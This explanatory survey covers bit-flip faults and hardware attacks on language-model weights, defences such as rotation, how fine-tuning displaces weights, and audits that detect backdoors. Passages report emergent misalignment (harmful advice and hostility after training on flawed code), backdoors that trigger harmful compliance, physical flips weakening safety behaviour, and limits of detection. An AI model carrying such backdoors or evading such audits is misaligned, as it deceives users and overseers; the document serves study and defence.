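Cosmic rays and ageing chips can flip bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated such faults in three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights, flipping one random bit in a random weight while the model answered a question. Average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on school science questions and from 42.4% to 38.2% on programming problems. One of the models averaged 65.5% across 13 tests without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit, and 61.9% with two in the same weight.

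A small average loss can come from a few very harmful flips among many harmless ones. Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they introduced faults into a model's float16 activations rather than its weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

They also ranked number formats by how well models recovered from faults in activations. Integers came first, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Huang and colleagues attribute bfloat16's poor recovery to its large exponent, but the 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits. The share of exponent bits may explain the difference between those two formats, since a random flip hits the exponent half the time in bfloat16 and a quarter of the time in the 32-bit format.

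Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested many random bit flips at once in OPT-125M, a small language model. In each of 500 trials, they gave every bit in the model's main weight matrices a 0.03% chance of flipping, which produced about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 it rose above 100, their threshold for failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

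Liu and Chen then looked for the cause of some of these failures and found that a single flip could reproduce them. In OPT-125M, one flip raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. They found similar flips in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models, the changed weight multiplied one of the largest inputs to its layer.

Their results for Llama-2-7B show that the length of a displacement can be a poor guide to its effect. A single flip raised the model's perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800. They also ran 1,000 trials with about 15.5 million random flips each, and the model failed in only one trial. If all the weights had the same step size, the random flips in each trial would move the model at least 1,600 times as far as the single flip.

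Qwen2.5-7B was more fragile, failing in 3.4% of 1,000 such trials. If each failure came from one critical bit, the model would have roughly 115 critical bits among 52 billion. A single random flip would almost never hit one, but finding just one by search would be enough to make the model fail.

### Flips on real hardware

All the language-model experiments above changed the weights in software, and Hong and colleagues simulated the hardware part of their study. Researchers have also produced damaging flips physically. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor that cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists other demonstrations, including one that degraded networks in ordinary computer memory and one that planted a hidden behaviour in a network with a single flip. Researchers have also weakened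 the safety behaviour of language models with physical flips.

Error-correcting memory, the standard protection, stores extra check bits with each small block of data to repair one wrong bit in the block and detect two. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, and until 2026 it was enough to stop the known attacks of this kind on graphics processors.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced errors that error correction could not fix. On a card with error correction on, they caused about one such error an hour, and each one made the processor unusable until someone reset it. They also used these errors to gain control of the system, but did not test the effect on model weights. For someone relying on a model's answers, three wrong bits in one block are more worrying than a visible crash, because error correction can misidentify them as a different error, change the wrong bit and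 pass on bad data without warning. Such errors were rare. With error correction off, the tests on four types of card found 387 blocks with two wrong bits and only two with three.

### Protecting the weights themselves

Software can add protection that doesn't depend on the memory hardware. Liu and Chen compared three approaches on 8-bit language models. Rewiring spreads the work of important connections over several others. Integrity checks store a short signature for each group of weights and look for groups that no longer match their signatures. Rotation, their own method, changes the weights so that none of them multiplies an extremely large input.

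| Protection | Highest failure rate under random flips (four models) | Chosen flips before perplexity passed 100 (eight models) | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 2 to 18 | none | none |
| Rewiring | 0% | 46 at most | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| Integrity checks | 100% | 100 at most | 2% to 5% | up to 131% |
| Rotation | 0% | 79 to over 100 | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

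The integrity checks failed under random flips because they repair a corrupted group of weights by suppressing the whole group instead of restoring its original values. At the flip rate in this test, about 70% of the groups of 512 weights contained at least one flip, so the repair disabled most of the model. The checks did better against a few chosen flips, which they were designed to handle. The running times for rewiring and integrity checks come from Liu and Chen's own implementations, and better-optimised ones might be faster.

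Huang and colleagues tested a different check, which compares the result of a matrix multiplication with a total computed separately. Applied to about 31% of the multiplication work, it prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from random faults. As they describe it, however, both sides of the comparison use the same stored weights. The check can therefore catch an error in the calculation, but it would miss a weight that had already changed in memory, because the totals would still match.

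Rotation uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If X holds a layer's inputs and W its weights, the output is

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

for any matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles. The software stores QᵀW in place of W and multiplies the inputs by Q as the model runs. A suitable Q spreads one large input evenly over all the others. With 4,096 inputs, a value of 500 becomes 4,096 values of about 7.8, so an error in any one weight does much less harm. Apart from small rounding differences, the model's outputs do not change. Braun and colleagues had found that networks computing the same function can differ in how well they tolerate noise, and rotation deliberately picks a more tolerant one.

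With rotation, none of the four models failed in any of its 1,000 random trials. Six of the eight models also withstood 100 chosen flips, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests after 100 flips. QuaRot, an earlier rotation method designed only for quantisation, did about as well on the larger models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotation in general.

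Liu and Chen also calculated that it would take 12,197 bit flips, spread over 4,095 weights, to reproduce in the rotated model the single flip that ruined Llama-2-7B. Rotation preserves lengths, so the displacement in weight space is as long as before, apart from rounding, and does similar damage. A smaller set of flips might also break the rotated model.

The method protects only the weights in the model's main matrices. It does not protect the embeddings, the weights that rescale each layer's input, or the step sizes of the integer format. One flip in a step size can change a whole group of weights.

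## Fine-tuned models: how far the weights moved and what changed

People mostly want to interpret displacements that came from fine-tuning, rather than from artificial edits such as noise, deletions and bit flips. Each fine-tuning step follows a gradient computed to change what the model does, so distance might be more informative about behaviour here than it is for random noise.

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the rule is usually a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

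### Equal movement, unequal effects

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model on competition programming problems. They trained it several times from the same starting weights, changing only which tests a program had to pass. The loosest rule counted only tests with very short inputs, so a slow brute-force program could earn the reward. The strictest rule counted every test, including those with inputs too large for a slow program to finish in time.

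The loosely and strictly trained models solved about the same number of hard problems. When they failed, the loosely trained models wrote more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, and the strictly trained ones wrote more that gave wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one. Both have 64 layers, numbered 0 to 63, so each layer would account for 1.56% of the squared difference if it were spread evenly. Layers 2 to 63 were all fairly close to that figure, and layers 0 and 1 were well below it.

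Hybrids with some layers from one model and the rest from the other showed which layers mattered for behaviour. Swapping layers 0 to 15, or 48 to 63, hardly changed the number of programs that ran out of time. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole difference between the two models, or slightly more. Layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half of it.

The outer half of the network therefore accounted for about half of the squared displacement but almost none of the behavioural difference. Layers 24 to 31 accounted for only about an eighth of the squared displacement. All the hybrids solved 32.8% to 37.4% of the hard problems, so the swaps had not simply damaged the model. The experiment tracked only one kind of behaviour, so the changes in the outer layers may affect other behaviours.

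Distance predicted behaviour better along the straight line between the two models. As the blend moved from the loose model to the strict one, time-outs fell and wrong answers rose smoothly. Extending the line by half its length past either model continued this shift in failures but barely changed the number of solved problems. Much farther out, the models often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

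The score again stayed nearly constant while individual answers changed. For 47% of the hard problems, some blends produced a correct solution and others did not. When at least one of two neighbouring blends solved a problem, both solved it over 80% of the time. For the most distant blends, this overlap fell to about 55%. Some of this variation is probably luck, because the researchers drew only ten answers per problem.

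How far such a line can be followed depends on the models. For a 7-billion-weight model, blends stayed usable over a narrower range. With another pair, trained for different ways of sampling answers, going past either end by half the distance between the two models made the model worse.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Training very few parameters can also change a model's performance a lot. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by training only a handful of parameters.

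| Numbers trained | GSM8K accuracy, reinforcement learning | GSM8K accuracy, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

These 13 numbers are not 13 of the model's weights. The method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the main directions of W itself and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and every matrix in the model can share the same ones. Changing one of them moves billions of weights together.

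The update takes up 26 bytes, but it changes nearly every weight in the matrices it applies to, and its length depends on how large the 13 trained numbers become. A count of trained numbers therefore can't be compared directly with a displacement such as the 6.34 reported for *Altair-Nidhogg*.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning needs to train so few numbers because it has less information to store. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, while a worked solution carries far more, including its wording and layout. Supervised training has to fit all of it because nothing marks which parts matter.

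The 15-point gain overstates how much the model learned about mathematics. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and different settings, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. Part of the larger gain may have come from adapting to the first test's format, as happened with the noisy copies that Gan and Isola selected.

Scores on harder problems did rise, however. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, which gave 55.2%. Training 196 numbers gave 53.2%. The comparison is somewhat rough because the starting and full-training scores came from another group's paper.

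Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen models to reach the same result on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the small update mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Gröger and colleagues gave the same explanation for why adding constant vectors to a model's activations worked.

### Narrow training, broad changes in conduct

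Small updates can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models then sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Other researchers later produced it in an open Qwen model with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

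This case is harder to audit than a gain in mathematics. The training data covered one narrow task, so testing only that task would miss the broader change. The adapter's size would not reveal the change either, since an equally small adapter can teach a harmless skill.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Another way to measure a displacement is to count the weights that changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related methods left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

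The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix. In the four models checked, the changes to a matrix had on average over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so a low-rank LoRA update could not reproduce them exactly. An update that changes few weights can therefore still span many directions. TinyLoRA changes nearly every weight, but along very few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs with all the previously unchanged weights frozen. The new models matched or beat the originals on every reported test. At the usual tolerance, 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights agreed with the originals, but most of that agreement was automatic because the frozen weights could not change.

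Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding when weights are stored. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per step, so the weight needs about 20 steps in the same direction before it rounds to a different bfloat16 value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the lost updates mainly to this combination of small learning rates and comparatively large weights.

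The number of changed weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance and ignored changes below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.00005 could change by almost 20% and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted any change in the stored value and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, it reported 53.8% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.4% using the fixed tolerance.

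When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity vanished. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16, and the resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) also found that switching from Adam to plain gradient steps changed far fewer weights while performing competitively. The share of changed weights can therefore differ greatly between models that work equally well.

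Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They argue that rounding alone cannot produce this pattern, partly because the training software keeps its running totals in 32-bit form. In their account, reinforcement learning tends to change weights outside the main directions of the original weight matrices, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

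One test of this account restricted which weights could change. Training only the weights most important to the main directions gave much worse results. Training only small weights outside those directions gave results close to those of ordinary training. So two equally sparse updates can differ a lot in what they achieve, depending on which weights they change.

Fine-tuning can change the same weights in two models but move them in unrelated directions. For example, changes of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) affect the same four weights but are at right angles. Wu and colleagues found that when two models learned mathematics through separate reinforcement learning runs from the same starting weights, their updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. Knowing the direction of one successful update therefore does little to help predict another.

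Wu and colleagues also merged such models using standard methods. Merging improved a pair of supervised models on GSM8K, but merging a pair of reinforcement learning models gave a worse result than the two models' average before merging. Zheng's blends succeeded, but those models had the same training data and differed only in the reward, while Wu's were public models with separate training recipes. Linear interpolation between two fine-tuned models may preserve performance only if they were trained in closely related ways.

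### Dropping most of a weight difference

Researchers can often discard much of a fine-tuning displacement without losing what the model learned. DARE, a method introduced in 2023, deletes a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten. Its developers found that this usually had little effect on models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and that some large models tolerated the deletion of 99%.

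Keeping a random fraction of the weight changes and scaling them up to compensate works because a layer's output adds up thousands of small contributions. Suppose 10,000 weight changes each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 10. Keeping a random tenth of them and multiplying those by ten still gives about 10, with a typical error of 0.3.

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 1, deleting 90% of that displacement at random and enlarging the rest produces a thinned model about 3 away from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model is therefore closer to the model before fine-tuning, which never learned the task, than to the thinned copy, which performs it almost as well.

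A displacement that can be compressed in one way may not be compressible in another. Zheng and colleagues decomposed the difference between their two programming models into separate directions, ordered by size. The ten largest in each layer accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared change, so keeping only those would discard most of it. They did not test how a model reduced this way would behave. TinyLoRA's results suggest that a model can sometimes improve when training is restricted to very few directions, but ordinary training need not produce such a compact update.

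### Testing distance as a predictor

Benjamin and colleagues followed one network's weights and outputs through training, and also trained an image classifier from three random starting points. The three networks' weights started far apart and moved farther apart during training. Yet their outputs were nearly the same at the start and changed in nearly the same way through the early part of training, diverging only later. Within a run, a network whose weights had moved farther from their starting values also had outputs that differed more from its starting outputs, though not in constant proportion.

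The same study also tested whether limiting changes in outputs prevents forgetting better than limiting changes in weights. A network learned eight digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Keeping its outputs stable on 1,024 remembered images protected the first task better than one well-known method that penalises movement of important weights, but less well than another. Limiting changes in weights can therefore work well if the penalty on each weight is suitably chosen.

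Shenfeld and colleagues asked more directly which measurement best predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to judge whether a handwritten digit was even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone, using many settings, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each measurement, they fitted a curve relating it to the lost accuracy.

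| Measurement of change | Variation in forgetting that the curve explains |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the digits | 96% |
| Total variation on the digits | 80% |
| Weight change, adjusted with the Fisher matrix | 58% |
| Weight change, largest effect in any one direction | 58% |
| Internal activity | 52% to 55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

The measurements of weight change gave some information about forgetting, but large shifts sometimes caused none and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The Fisher-adjusted distance did only moderately well, even though it should closely track the change in outputs when the weights move a short way. Either the weights had probably moved too far for that approximation to hold, or the version of the Fisher matrix used was probably too rough.

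KL divergence on the digits predicted forgetting on clothing, which is surprising because the measurement doesn't involve clothing. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers found the correct answers closest to the original network's predictions and trained a network on them. It forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, which keeps its outputs closer to the original model's. Two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than two that used fixed answers, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that changing fewer weights might be the reason, but the 32-bit models in *RL's Razor* performed just as well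 without sparse updates.

The link between KL and forgetting is weaker in language models. In the experiments with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the link across several models, training methods and datasets, and found a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation for a straight-line fit. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the gap. Even so, measuring KL on one task does not replace testing the abilities one cares about.

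### Comparing weight change with internal activity

Layer-by-layer comparisons of public models support the same conclusion as Zheng's swaps. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* examined six base models, each with an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version. For each layer, it compared the relative size of the weight change with the change in the layer's activity. To measure the change in activity, it placed each part of a network on a scale based on how similar its activity was to that of the other parts, then recorded how far each layer moved.

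Across the 12 comparisons, the median rank correlation between weight change and the activity measure was −0.014, practically zero. Weight change was spread over the layers, while the activity measure had clear peaks. The activity measure does not describe outputs, so this result alone does not show that weight change is unrelated to behaviour.

A second experiment tested behaviour by copying a block of neighbouring layers from each reasoning-trained model into the matching instruction-tuned model, with no further training. Blocks chosen by their change in activity raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three mathematics tests. Blocks of the same width at the peaks of weight change gave lower average accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and test.

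With the chosen block of layers transplanted, the receiving model still solved 91.9% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 82.2% when the transplanted block did not overlap the chosen one.

The activity measure can also miss improvements. In one model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, the pattern in the chosen layers was almost complete after 12,000 steps, but accuracy on competition problems rose by another 13 to 18 points. The effect of swapping layers can also depend on the direction of the swap. Copying six layers from a medical model into its parent raised the parent's score on medical questions by 6.4 points, but copying the parent's layers into the medical model did not lower its score. The six layers were therefore enough to transfer some medical ability, but the medical model did not need its own versions of them to maintain its score.

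### Reading the structure of a difference

A weight difference contains much more information than its length alone. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the main directions of this difference to look for hidden behaviours, such as backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the text, then does something unexpected, such as complying with a harmful request.

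WeightWatch splits the change in a weight matrix into singular directions and keeps the 20 largest. It does this for two matrices per layer, giving 40 directions. As the model runs, WeightWatch records how closely the model's activity lines up with each direction. It sets the normal range from ordinary conversations and flags any text that produces values outside that range. Using it doesn't require knowing the trigger or having the fine-tuning data.

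| Altered models | Relevant texts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, four types | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoor added with LoRA, several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoors added by training all weights | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Models trained to forget a subject | 36%, 91% and 95% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

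Zhong and Raghunathan give a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the LoRA model, with a rate of 67%. They think the method did poorly on that model because its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the method had already counted activity linked to those words as normal. The method did much better when they repeated the test with rarer triggers.

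False alarms become less frequent as the software sees more text. After n conversations, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low along a given direction is about 2/n. With 32 layers there are 1,280 directions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2,560/n. This upper limit falls below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. Even a rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily conversations, and real uses of a trigger might be far rarer.

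The same directions can help researchers explore what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and used another model to summarise the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo and Llama. Qwen used emoji most often, in 50% of suitable replies, but OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions did not predict the size of the effect.

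Such an audit finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations it examines, so it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. It can also miss subjects that were present in training. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled OLMo fine-tuning data, yet none of the directions was labelled as political. The researchers suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

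WeightWatch also depends on the largest directions being the important ones. Relying on those directions worked for most of these backdoors, including those added through reinforcement learning. It may work less well when the change is spread over many directions, as in the difference between Zheng's programming models, where the ten largest directions accounted for less than a fifth of the squared change.

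Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a secret code appeared. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes. With the adapter active, a fine-tuned model could correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

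On the 100 fine-tunes held back for testing, another language model rated the adapter's answers 4.76 out of 5 on average. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training. But all 100 test models had a hidden topic, so these scores do not measure how often the adapter would wrongly report one for a harmless model.

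The method also needs thousands of labelled examples of the kind of change it should detect. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news that a model had learned. It did this well, but an adapter trained for one of the two tasks was essentially useless for the other. Adapters trained on small LoRA updates handled larger ones well. Performance on fine-tunes that had changed all the weights stayed strong for one 4-billion-weight model but dropped for another.

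Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.
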